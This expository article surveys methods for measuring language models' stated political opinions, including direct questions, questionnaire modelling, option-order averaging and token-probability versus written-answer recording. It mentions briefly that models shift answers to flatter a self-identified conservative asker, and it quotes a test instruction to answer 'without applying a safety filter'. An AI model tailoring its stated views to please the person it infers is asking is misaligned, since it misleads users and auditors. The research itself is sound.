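# Measuring the stated opinions of language models: full questionnaires compared with direct questions

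## What counts as a model's stated opinion, and four ways to ask for it

Large language models are programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. A chatbot asked about wealth taxes or the death penalty will often take a side. For several years researchers have tried to measure which side, using tools that pollsters and political scientists built for people: opinion polls, values surveys, and online quizzes that match voters to parties. Most of these studies place the leading models left of centre. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) note in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that this result now circulates widely in public debate. How far it can be trusted depends on how the researchers asked their questions, and their methods have differed considerably.

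The practical reason for studying models' opinions is that they may influence users, who ask models to summarise news and explain policy. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, argue that a model which keeps framing such matters from one political angle can shift what its users regard as reasonable or extreme. Ordinary tests of models can't measure these opinions, because they rely on an answer sheet and a question about the death penalty has none. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, point out that any reply to such a question, even a refusal, expresses a position. That position is hard to guess in advance, because the people who wrote the training text, the workers who rated the model's replies and the designers all influence it.

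A model's *stated opinion* is the position it expresses when asked. The term doesn't imply that the model believes anything. Santurkar and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote, saying that they write "LM opinions" for brevity and take these to reflect the humans involved in a model's design. Even in people, beliefs can't be observed directly, and asking about them may change them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) recounts that researchers therefore often judge a method of eliciting beliefs by how well its results predict actions.

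*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) tested whether models could name the trait that a standard questionnaire item measures. They mostly could, with average scores between 0.69 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For example, an item about having "a forgiving nature" is easy to recognize as a measure of agreeableness. A model that can recognize the trait may answer many items about it consistently without having a settled disposition.

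### Tokens, base models and examples

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Santurkar and colleagues illustrate this with a poll question on how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, which they put to an OpenAI model along with a line giving it the role of a Democrat. The log probabilities were −0.6 for the letter A ("a great deal"), −0.8 for B ("a fair amount") and below −13 for the other two, or about 55% for A, 45% for B and almost zero for the others. Recording only the most likely letter would give "A" and leave out that B was nearly as likely.

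A *base model* has learned only to continue text, so it may well follow a survey question with another survey question. An *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further to follow instructions as an assistant, so it is much more likely to reply "yes" or "no". In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) put political questions to base models with no preparation, and "yes" and "no" were usually not among the ten most likely next tokens.

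One remedy is *in-context examples*, question-and-answer pairs that the researcher puts in the prompt before the question of interest. Even a base model given "Capital of France? Paris. Capital of Japan? Tokyo. Capital of Peru?" tends to continue with the name of a city, because the earlier pairs set the pattern.

### One item under four procedures

Haller and colleagues took this statement from a Swiss election questionnaire: "Someone who is not guilty has nothing to fear from state security measures." Suppose it follows sixty questions on Swiss policy, starting with one about raising the retirement age and one about subsidies for health insurance premiums. A researcher can present the statement to a model in four ways.

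| Procedure | What precedes the model's answer to the item | Who gave the earlier answers | Requests to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Only the instruction and the item itself | Nobody | One per item |
| Battery | The entire questionnaire, then the answers written so far | The model | One in all |
| Sequential questionnaire | Sixty questions, each with its answer | The model | One per item, each longer than the last |
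| Questionnaire modelling | Sixty questions, each with its answer | A real person | One per respondent for each item of interest |

The direct question is the simplest method, and many studies use it. Haller and colleagues told the model to respond with "yes" or "no", asked whether it agreed with the statement, and ended the prompt with "Your response:". They started each item with an empty context, so no other item could influence the answer. But the model then has only the exact wording to go on, and a paraphrase can change a "no" to a "yes".

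Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), whose *QSTN* software runs questionnaires on models, distinguish two ways of giving a model many items in one conversation. In a battery, one message lists all the questions and the model answers them in one long reply. When it reaches the question on state security, the context holds the sixty answers it has just written and also any questions that come later in the list. In a sequential questionnaire, the researcher asks about the retirement age, waits for the reply, then asks about premium subsidies with the first exchange still in the context, and continues through the list. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked 143 questions this way in a single conversation to study how a model's answers relate to one another.

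In both formats, earlier answers can influence later ones. Researchers sometimes want this influence, since people's views on different questions are also related. But it can also be mere repetition, where a run of "no" answers makes another "no" more likely regardless of the question.

Haller and colleagues introduced questionnaire modelling, which uses almost the same prompt, except that the sixty answers come from a real respondent, in their case one of 192 elected members of the Swiss parliament. One prompt might show a politician's yes to a higher retirement age, no to more money for premium subsidies, and fifty-eight other answers, followed by the state-security item with its answer missing. The researchers repeat this for every politician, average the predicted probability of "yes", and compare that average with the share of politicians who said yes.

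The prompt puts the politician's answers where the assistant's own replies would go, without mentioning that there is a person to imitate. It differs from a sequential questionnaire only in who supplied the answers.

That substitution changes what the researcher measures. A model that is good at questionnaire modelling should predict "yes" for some politicians and "no" for others, so no single prediction is the model's stated opinion in the everyday sense. The researcher instead measures whether the predictions err in the same direction on average.

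Haller and colleagues anticipate the objection that a direct question might get closer to a model's underlying leaning. They reply that they define bias in relation to context, so a model that ignores sixty informative answers and falls back on one side is more biased than a model that adjusts to them. This reply redefines what is being measured more than it answers the objection. They also grant that a large model with a low bias score may still show biases when it has no context.

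### The questionnaires

The *Political Compass Test*, a website public since 2001, presents 62 propositions, each with four options from strong disagreement to strong agreement. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) gives the example "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral". The test uses the answers to compute two coordinates between −10 and 10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

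Voting advice questionnaires have a more practical purpose. Candidates for the Swiss parliament fill in *Smartvote* before an election, voters answer the same questions, and the site ranks the candidates by how closely their answers match the voter's. According to Smartvote's *Frequently asked questions*, the site issued over 2.1 million recommendations for the 2023 elections, and about one voter in five used it. The full version that year had 75 questions: 60 on policy, seven on general values (including the state-security statement), and eight on budget allocation. Studies of models tend to leave out the budget questions.

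Germany's *Wahl-O-Mat*, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), compares users with parties instead of individual candidates. Users can agree or disagree with each statement, stay neutral or skip it, and they can give some topics double weight (heise online, *Less than two weeks until the election*, 2025). The edition for the 2025 federal election had 38 statements and was used 26 million times (bpb, *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich*, 2025).

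The World Values Survey is academic and much larger. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, reached more than 80,000 respondents in 64 countries and societies. Interviewers conduct it and record most answers as scores, often from 1 to 10. The survey needs some editing before a model can sensibly answer it. Libovický dropped the questions about income, health and personal experience, and changed "your life" to "human life" so that models would refuse less often.

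Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from fifteen polls by the Pew Research Center, a US opinion polling organisation, and put them as direct questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they turned the probabilities of the answer letters into a distribution and compared it with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. Their measure takes into account the order of the options. If every respondent picks "a great deal", the first of four options, a model that puts all its probability on the second option is one step away out of a possible three, and scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model that puts all its probability on "not at all", the last option, scores 0. Measures that ignore the order would give both models the same score.

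On most topics, the models matched the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. All 60 groups were closer to the public than any model was. The base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback came closest to liberal, educated and wealthier people. The newest of these OpenAI models was closer to conservatives on religion, however, and it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, which no real group of respondents does. All nine models are now several generations out of date, so these results describe past models, but the measure is still in use.

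### Fixed keys and reference populations

Libovický sorts the ways of scoring a model's answers into two kinds. With a *fixed key*, the test's designer decides beforehand which answers count as left or right, and by how much. The Political Compass works like this, although its website doesn't publish the key. Debevc and colleagues worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting weights to the coordinates the site returned. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic axis, 43 affect the social axis, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other shifts the coordinate by an average of 1.11 points on an economic item and 0.47 on a social one. A few changed answers can therefore noticeably shift a model's position on the economic axis.

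The scoring key also determines where the centre lies, and that point need not match the average person's views. Random answers also score at the centre on average, so a small model that scores near it may be moderate, or it may not be responding to the content of the questions at all.

Scoring against a *reference population* replaces the designer's judgement with people's actual answers. The score is then easy to interpret (this model agrees less often than these people do), but it holds only for those people. Haller and colleagues use elected Swiss politicians because they assume these politicians represent the Swiss electorate better than the full field of candidates would. A perfect match isn't necessarily good, because, as Santurkar and colleagues observe, a model that reproduced public opinion exactly would also reproduce the public's prejudices.

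Törnberg and Schimmel scored the same six models on the Political Compass items and on 1,540 Pew questions. On the Political Compass items, all six were left of centre, scoring between −1.23 and −0.42 on the authors' own scale from −2 to 2. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63% of the Pew questions. The Pew result is easier to interpret and much less dramatic, but it depends on the mix of questions. On the 293 questions that divide the parties most, the share rises to between 75 and 82%.

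### Stability, meaning and prediction

Each of the four procedures raises three separate questions: whether the result is stable, what the number means, and whether it predicts anything else the model does. A good answer to one does little to answer the others. For example, in the experiments of Haller and colleagues, one base model, OLMo, answered "no" to every item in questionnaire modelling, which is an extremely stable result but reveals nothing about the model's politics.

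Törnberg and Schimmel added one sentence to the prompt in which the person asking identifies as a conservative Republican. On 500 strongly partisan questions, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. They conclude that the usual score partly measures how a model adapts to the person it infers is asking, so even a score that stayed the same under every rewording might not describe the model alone.

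Questionnaire answers may not predict what a model says in ordinary use, since few people talk to a chatbot by giving it a questionnaire. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) objects that survey formats force a model to choose an option or place itself on a scale, whereas a real conversation requires neither. Santurkar and colleagues also left open whether their multiple-choice results would carry over to ordinary use.

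Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared models' questionnaire answers with their choices in a task closer to a real decision. He gave Smartvote to 66 models, then had eight leading ones vote on 48 actual Swiss referendums after reading a summary from the official booklet. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on Smartvote, but most of the eight agreed most with the centre on the referendums. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict its direction on the referendums (rank correlation −0.25, p = 0.55), though with eight models the test could have detected only a very strong relationship.

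## Asking a single question directly, and how wording and format change the answer

Haller and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, two paraphrases of the state-security item and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The first read "Innocent individuals have no need to fear state security measures." The second made the same claim about "a person who has not committed any crime", who "does not need to be anxious" about such measures. The model answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, so the first wording alone would suggest that the model is wary of state surveillance, and the second alone would suggest the opposite.

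Large differences between wordings are not unusual. Haller and colleagues tried 50 paraphrases of each of seven value statements on five instruction-tuned models. Averaged over the statements, the standard deviation across paraphrases was 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 37 for OLMo, with the other three models in between. Variation that large can easily move an answer from one side of 50% to the other.

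### The steps of a direct question

To ask a direct question, a researcher picks an item and decides which answers to allow, perhaps "yes" and "no", or four steps from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The researcher then writes an instruction, orders the options, labels each with a letter or number, and ends the prompt with a cue such as "Answer:". The model receives this prompt with nothing else in its context. The researcher records either the reply or the probabilities of the allowed answers, turns the result into a score, and repeats the process for the next item. The next section covers the problems with choosing between replies and probabilities.

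Most of these steps involve decisions that have nothing to do with politics, such as whether to label the answers with letters or numbers and whether to list agreement first or last. If the method measured only the model's stated opinion, these decisions would have little effect on the results.

### Rewording the item

Haller, Vamvas and Jäger (2024), in *Yes, no, maybe?*, tested 500 paraphrases of each Political Compass statement, at a time when most studies used fewer than ten. Even models with high overall stability reversed their answers on some paraphrases. Stability also varied a lot between statements for the same model, so a high average is weak evidence that any particular answer is stable. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tried five prompting techniques on nine models and 24 sensitive political issues, and also found that the techniques changed some positions but not others.

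*Yes, no, maybe?* also reports that models agreed more with statements that had a more positive tone. This is more troubling than random variation because it biases answers in one direction. If a questionnaire worded one side's views more positively, even unintentionally, it would collect more agreement for that side.

People's answers also change with wording, so one would expect some change from a model trained on human text. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, tested whether models' answers change in the same way people's do. They paired original questions from Pew polls with modified versions, making 2,578 pairs, and drew 50 answers to each version from nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation.

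Some of the modifications are known to sway people. For example, one original question asks whether the United States is more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak, and the modified version starts with "Wouldn't you agree". Other modifications were typing errors that people easily read past, as in "Ovearll, do you tihnk sicence has made life eaiser". No model shifted in the same direction as people on all five of the biases tested, and every model shifted significantly under typing errors. People with firm opinions are harder to sway by wording, but Tjuatja and colleagues found no similar, consistent link between how evenly a model spread its answers and how far it shifted.

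Asking for a "yes" or "no" also affects the answer. Survey guides advise against yes/no and agree/disagree questions because people tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that rewording questions as yes/no questions significantly changed models' answers across tasks and languages. The Political Compass consists entirely of agree/disagree statements.

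### The order and labels of the options

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to answer 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. One question asks whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months.

They use two versions of that question to illustrate the problem. With "A. Yes" and "B. No", the model puts 82% of its probability on A and 11% on B. With the answers swapped, so that A means "no", it still puts 80% on A and 15% on B. As a share of the probability on A and B combined, "yes" gets about 88% in the first version and 16% in the second. The average is about 52%, close to even, because nearly all of the apparent opinion was a preference for the letter A.

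Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this preference by showing the options in every possible order (or a large sample of orders, for the longer questions) and comparing how often the models chose A with how often they would by chance. On a two-option question, a model that always picks A exceeds chance by 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. All the models had a substantial preference, strongest in the small ones. It persisted when A was not first in the list, so the letter has an effect separate from its position.

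Averaging over the orders removed the preference and left base models' answers close to an even split on every question, including the one about giving birth, to which most people answer "no". Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question. GPT-4's answers were the closest to those of real people, but they were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

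This casts doubt on Santurkar and colleagues' finding that base models are closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. In the Pew polls, those groups' answers are spread most evenly, so any model that answers almost at random will resemble them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their analysis on the Pew polls and on international surveys and again found that models looked closest to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers.

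The census questions are a poor test of political opinion, though. A model hasn't given birth and has no health insurance, so an even split may be as sensible as any other answer. The evidence that something remains after averaging is more encouraging for newer models answering political questions.

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, found that the models they tested favored the last answer option. They gave nine instruction-tuned models 62 World Values Survey items in their original form and with various alterations, 25 times each, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. When they reversed the options, all nine models chose the originally first answer more often now that it came last. The smallest increase was 5%, while Llama 3.1 8B chose that answer more than twenty times as often. Survey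 researchers call this recency bias, and it is common in people who hear the options read aloud.

Larger models gave more stable answers. Reversing the options left the distribution of the 25 answers unchanged on 69% of items for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 50% for Llama 3.3 70B, but on only 8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Answers were also more stable on short scales than on ten-point ones. Paraphrasing the question and reversing the options together reduced stability the most in every model but one.

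A preference for the letter A and a preference for the last option can both be real. The two teams tested mostly different models with different formats, and one measured the effect of an option's letter while the other measured the effect of its position. Researchers have no standard correction to subtract, because the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the layout.

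Changes to the prompt also affect answers to factual questions, but less than answers to opinion questions. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared three sets of factual questions with three sets of opinion questions, including the Political Compass, on models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each question and each type of prompt change, they calculated the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer. A score of 1 means the answer never changed. The average score was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions.

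| What changed in the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout (spacing, separators, capitals) | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase of the instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

The figures for option order look too low to trust. A model that knows the answer to a factual question should pick it wherever it appears in the list, and these model families get most such questions right. The figures are possibly low because the comparison used option letters after the options had moved, which would count a model as inconsistent when it chose the same answer under a different letter. The description of the shuffling mentions keeping track of the correct answer where one exists, but opinion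 questions don't have one. Without the option-order row, the averages are about 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for opinion questions, so opinion questions are still less stable, by a slightly smaller margin.

The fairly high 0.888 in the paraphrase row doesn't contradict the flips on state security, because Kamal and colleagues reworded the instruction, while Haller and colleagues reworded the item itself.

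### The wording of the instruction

The wording of an instruction such as "answer with one of the following options" can affect a model's answer more than the wording of the item, even though the instruction has no political content. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, tested this with two personality questionnaires on 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They asked each model to answer as one of five characters. They wrote five equivalent versions each of the character description, the instruction, the item and the option symbols, with the symbols ranging from "1 to 5" through Roman numerals to "x1 to x5". This gives 5⁴ = 625 prompts per item and character that should all produce the same answer.

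On the standard Big Five personality questionnaire, the answers to two such prompts differed by an average of half a point to one point on the five-point scale, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction and the option symbols contributed more to this difference than rewording the item or the character description. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and Llama models to the symbols. For a substantial share of items, these supposedly neutral changes explained more of the variation than switching characters, the only change that should have mattered. The models were small and the questions weren't political, so the proportions may well be different for a leading model asked about tax policy.

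Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, varied both the instruction and the political statement they gave to models. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey and had GPT-4 write two more versions of each, one that kept the meaning and one that expressed the opposite political view. In one opposite version, for example, praise for a strong leader who can ignore parliament became praise for a democratic leader who answers to the voters. They combined the three versions with ten openings, including "Please give your opinion on the provided statement", "Decide on the truthfulness of this statement" and no opening at all, which gave 30 prompts per statement. They collected three replies to each prompt from each of 11 models, for a total of 88,110 responses.

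The opposite versions are there to deal with models that agree with everything. For the left-wing statements, Faulborn and colleagues subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree, and they do the same for the right-wing statements. The final score is

(right − left) / 2

and runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with every statement gets 1 on both sides, so its final score is 0. A model that agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and 30% of right-wing ones, and disagrees with the rest, gets 0.6 and −0.4, which makes −0.5 overall.

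The scores were often unstable and the choice of prompt affected them significantly, but the direction of the lean was more stable than its size. Instruction-tuned models still generally scored left of centre, though the Political Compass items exaggerated the lean of some of them, particularly GPT-3.5.

### Averaging over many formats

The best defence of direct questions is that, although wording and format change the answers, researchers can vary both and ask each question many times. Pollsters have long known that the order of options affects people, so they shuffle it between interviews and average the results. The same method can work more thoroughly for models, because a researcher can put one item to one model in hundreds of formats without the earlier attempts influencing the later ones. The *QSTN* software of Kreutner and colleagues already automates much of this work, including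 shuffling options and using alternative labels. On this view, the flip between two paraphrases is a reason not to trust a single prompt, but the average over many prompts may still be informative.

Debevc and colleagues have taken this approach a long way with the Political Compass. They tested eight models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3, under 300 *configurations*, each a complete recipe for presenting the test. A configuration fixes

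- the language (one of 14);
- an introductory remark, or none;
- the wording of the instruction;
- whether the question or the options come first;
- the style of the option keys (capital letters, small letters, or numbers from one or from zero);
- the arrangement of the options;
- the length and the wording of the character description, when the model is to play a political character.

One configuration might present the propositions in Slovenian, with the options listed first and labelled with lowercase letters. The next might present them in Persian, with numbered options and an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter".

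With the characters included, there are 134,400 possible combinations, too many to run. Debevc and colleagues therefore used Latin hypercube sampling to choose 300 configurations in which the values of each factor appear about equally often. Each language, for example, appears in about 21 configurations, and each style of key in about 75. They put all 62 propositions to the model under each configuration, took the probabilities of the four options, and calculated the expected position on both axes with the scoring key they had reconstructed. They repeated everything at three levels of numerical precision, since people often run compressed versions of open models. Compression made the least difference of all the factors.

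Most of the models' average positions were still in the libertarian-left quarter of the compass. This is the encouraging evidence mentioned earlier that, on political items, newer models show a lean that remains after averaging. But in the seven models above the smallest size, language, introductory remarks, instruction wording, option order and the wording of the character all still had statistically significant effects on both axes. With 5,400 runs per model, almost any real effect would be significant, so the effect sizes are more informative than the significance tests.

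Language was among the strongest influences, often shifting a coordinate by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points on the scale from −10 to 10. The shifts followed no obvious pattern. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved the scores about as much as French or German did, so scarce training text doesn't seem to explain them. In every language, models playing a left-libertarian character stayed closer to that corner than to the opposite one. Debevc and colleagues conclude that the models represent political positions in much the same way in every language and that translation shifts the coordinates slightly. That seems reasonable, although this design can't separate the effect of a particular translation from a real difference in how a model answers in that language. A half-point gap between two models therefore means little if one team asked in English and the other in German.

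The list of factors doesn't include the wording of the propositions. Translation rewords them in a sense, but within any one language every configuration uses the same sentence for a given proposition. A flip like the one on state security would therefore go unnoticed. Averaging removes only the effects of factors the researcher varied, so the average would still lean toward whichever answer the original phrasing favours.

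### Why a careless answering strategy can look political

The order of the options needs special treatment on the Political Compass because a model can appear to hold political views just by always picking the option in the same position. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picked the first option, usually "Strongly disagree", would score about (0.0, +4.36), which is centrist on economics and markedly authoritarian on social questions.

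They attribute this to the larger number of social items, but the balance of the items matters more. Agreement counts as left-wing on nine of the 18 economic items and right-wing on the other nine, so giving the same answer to every item cancels out. The 43 social items split 31 to 12, which leaves 19 that don't cancel. The two extreme answers to a social item are 0.47 points apart on average, so each is about 0.235 points from the midpoint. Multiplying that by 19 gives about 4.5, close to the reported figure.

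To remove this effect, Debevc and colleagues present the options in four arrangements, reversing the order of the answers, the order of the keys, or both.

| Arrangement | Options from top to bottom | A model that always picks the top option answers | A model that always picks "A" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A Strongly disagree, B Disagree, C Agree, D Strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
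| Answers reversed | A Strongly agree, B Agree, C Disagree, D Strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Keys reversed | D Strongly disagree, C Disagree, B Agree, A Strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| Both reversed | D Strongly agree, C Agree, B Disagree, A Strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

Either strategy produces "Strongly disagree" in two of the four arrangements and "Strongly agree" in the other two. These answers are equally far from the middle of each item's scale, so they average to zero on every item, and the final position is (0, 0). A model that always picks the second option or the letter C also ends up at (0, 0), as does one that guesses at random. Reversing the answers alone would make both strategies in the table cancel out, but varying the keys separately helps distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for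 a position.

Changing the arrangement of the options doesn't detect a model that always agrees. Such a model chooses "Strongly agree" wherever it appears, so it gives the same answer in all four arrangements and ends up about 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis, on the opposite side from the first example. The opposite statements used by Faulborn and colleagues would detect this. A careful study of agree/disagree items needs both precautions because they address different faults.

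### Why a score near the origin doesn't prove centrism

Permutation averaging makes a score far from the origin more credible, since a preference for a letter or position can no longer produce it. Such a preference now produces a score near the origin, as random guessing and real moderation also do, so scores there become even more ambiguous.

Debevc and colleagues identify real moderation by looking at individual answers. They measure how often a model's most likely answer is one of the two strong options, and how often it points in the libertarian-left direction expected from earlier studies. A model that ignores the propositions should score 0.50 on the second measure.

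Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, scored 0.50 on both axes but chose a strong option on 79% of economic items and 78% of social ones. Its position near the origin therefore comes from strong answers in opposite directions that cancel out, not from moderation. When Debevc and colleagues told the much larger Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, its share of strong answers on economic items fell from 61% to 21%, while 64% of its answers still pointed left. Mild answers with some consistent direction are closer to what people usually mean by moderate.

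If a model answers the test at random, its scores on individual runs scatter around the origin, with a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. It could therefore easily look mildly left-wing or right-wing in a study that gave it the test only once.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An average over 300 configurations can hide very different behaviour. A model may be torn between two answers under every format, or it may be certain each time but of different things. Debevc and colleagues distinguish these cases with a standard identity, the law of total variance. Writing C for the coordinate and s for the configuration,

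Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first term, *response entropy*, measures how widely the model's own probabilities spread the result within one configuration, averaged over all configurations. The second, *prompt sensitivity*, measures how much the expected result varies across configurations. They split the second term into the part that the known factors explain and a remainder.

The split between the two depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how closely a model follows its probabilities when choosing a token. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities as they are. Lower values make the most likely token even more likely, and at 0 the model always picks it, which is called greedy decoding. Many researchers use greedy decoding because the same prompt then gives the same answer every time, which makes the answers look stable.

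Greedy decoding can make a small effect of wording look large. Suppose a model's answers can place it only at −4 or at 0, and it lands on −4 with a probability of 55% under one wording and 45% under another. The expected positions are −2.2 and −1.8, so the wording hardly matters. Prompt sensitivity accounts for a variance of 0.04 and response entropy for 3.96. With greedy decoding, the first wording always gives −4 and the second always gives 0, so a trivial change of wording seems to turn a left-wing model into a centrist one. The total variance is still 4, but all of it now comes from prompt sensitivity.

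Debevc and colleagues found much the same in their four largest models. Total volatility stayed roughly flat as they varied the temperature from 0 to 2, but at lower temperatures more of it came from prompt sensitivity and less from response entropy. This shift was much larger in the Qwen models than in the Gemma models, whose probabilities were already lopsided. They chose a temperature of 1 as a compromise, since higher temperatures also blurred the differences between the political characters.

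Some of the inconsistency that Kamal and colleagues measured probably comes from near-ties. They ran everything at temperature 0, so a model whose probability of agreeing falls from 51% to 49% counts as having changed its answer, just like one that goes from near-certain agreement to near-certain disagreement. Researchers can distinguish these cases if they record the probabilities and not only the winning answer.

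## Turning a model's output into a recorded answer

Recording probabilities helps only if they reflect what the model would go on to write. A chatbot asked about state security may begin its reply with "I", "Sure" or "That", and a researcher can't count any of those words as an answer. Every procedure, from a single direct question to questionnaire modelling, therefore needs a rule for turning output into data. Researchers mainly use four rules, which can give quite different results for the same model and question.

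### Four recording methods

To *read token probabilities*, the researcher looks up how likely each allowed answer is as the next token. The model doesn't need to write anything. Variants such as "yes" and "YES" count as the same answer, so the researcher adds their probabilities.

*Restricting the output* means allowing the model to write only options from a list. At each step, software blocks every token that couldn't lead to one of those options. In *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), models filled in a form with one field, which accepted only the survey's own options.

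*Classifying a free answer* means letting the model reply without a set format and then having a person, a program or another model assign the reply to one of the options.

The researcher can also ask the model for a *stated distribution*, a percentage for each option, such as "yes 70, no 30". The model writes these numbers as text, so they may not match its token probabilities. The meaning of 70% is clear if the question is how a particular person would answer, but if the question is about the model's own view, 70% could be its confidence, the strength of its agreement or a guess about people in general.

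Suppose a model answering freely would reply to the state-security item, "I'm wary of that claim, because surveillance can harm innocent people too." A classifier would record this as disagreement. A researcher reading token probabilities would instead compare how likely "yes" and "no" are as the first word, although the model would have started with neither. Restricting the output would force the model to start with one of them.

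### What renormalizing hides

"Yes" and "no" rarely add up to exactly 100%, so researchers usually rescale them. Haller and colleagues use

score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

This is harmless when the two words together have nearly all the probability. The invented figures below show the effect when they have only 4%.

| | "Yes" | "No" | All other tokens | Renormalized "yes" | "Yes" if the other tokens all led to "no", or all to "yes" |
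|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 75% to 75% |
| Model B | 3% | 1% | 96% | 75% | 3% to 99% |
| Model B, reworded item | 2% | 2% | 96% | 50% | 2% to 98% |

Models A and B get the same score, although A nearly always answers the question and B almost never does. The score also omits what B would have written instead, which might be a refusal, a balanced discussion or another survey question. Small changes in B's probabilities can change its score a lot, and moving one percentage point from "yes" to "no" lowers it by 25 points. Renormalizing keeps the odds of "yes" to "no" at three to one but widens the gap between their probabilities from 2 percentage points to 50.

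A simple precaution is to report the leftover probability next to the score. Kang (2026) did this for every answer in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*. Kang also calculated how far the results could move if all the leftover probability went one way or the other, much as in the last column of the table.

Considering only the most likely tokens can distort the score further. Haller and colleagues used the top ten. If Model B's "no" came eleventh, its probability would count as zero and the score would rise to 100% "yes". If both words are missing, the formula divides zero by zero. Haller and colleagues gave such cases a separate code and counted them as wrong predictions when calculating accuracy.

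This problem is most common with base models, which tend to answer a direct question with neither word. The other three methods don't easily solve it. Restricting the output forces a choice between two continuations to which the model gives low probability, a free reply may not answer the question, and a stated distribution requires the model to follow instructions. In-context examples work better, which is one reason Haller and colleagues could compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions in questionnaire modelling but not with direct questions.

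### First tokens and written answers

Reading a model's answer from its probabilities made sense when most language models couldn't follow instructions and their free text was hard to interpret. Researchers kept using the method after instruction-tuned models arrived. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested whether it still worked for these models.

One study tested six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on 414 of the Pew opinion questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used, presenting each question's options in ten different orders. For every question, it compared the most probable option letter at the first token with the option the model chose in its written reply. The two differed 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% for the largest. Refusals explained some of these differences, but far from all of them.

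Stricter instructions, such as telling the model to start with a single letter, generally reduced the mismatch between the most probable first token and the written answer, but did not remove it. Showing a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" backfired. With the largest Llama 2 model, C was then the most probable first token about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction, while the written answers were spread more evenly. A researcher who read only the probabilities would usually have recorded C as the model's opinion because it was the letter in the example.

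Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) followed up with factual multiple-choice questions in *Look at the Text*. They found that written answers were also more stable under typing errors and reordered options, but only when the two methods often disagreed. For Mistral 7B, where the methods disagreed on only 10% of questions, written answers had no advantage. Some of the trouble was mechanical, because Llama 2 models began their replies with a space and Gemma usually began with the word "Answer:". Reading a later token helped slightly.

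These models are now old, and the mismatch was already much smaller in the larger ones, so the 66% shouldn't be taken as typical of current systems. The check is still worthwhile and takes little effort. A researcher can generate some full replies and see how often they match the recorded letters.

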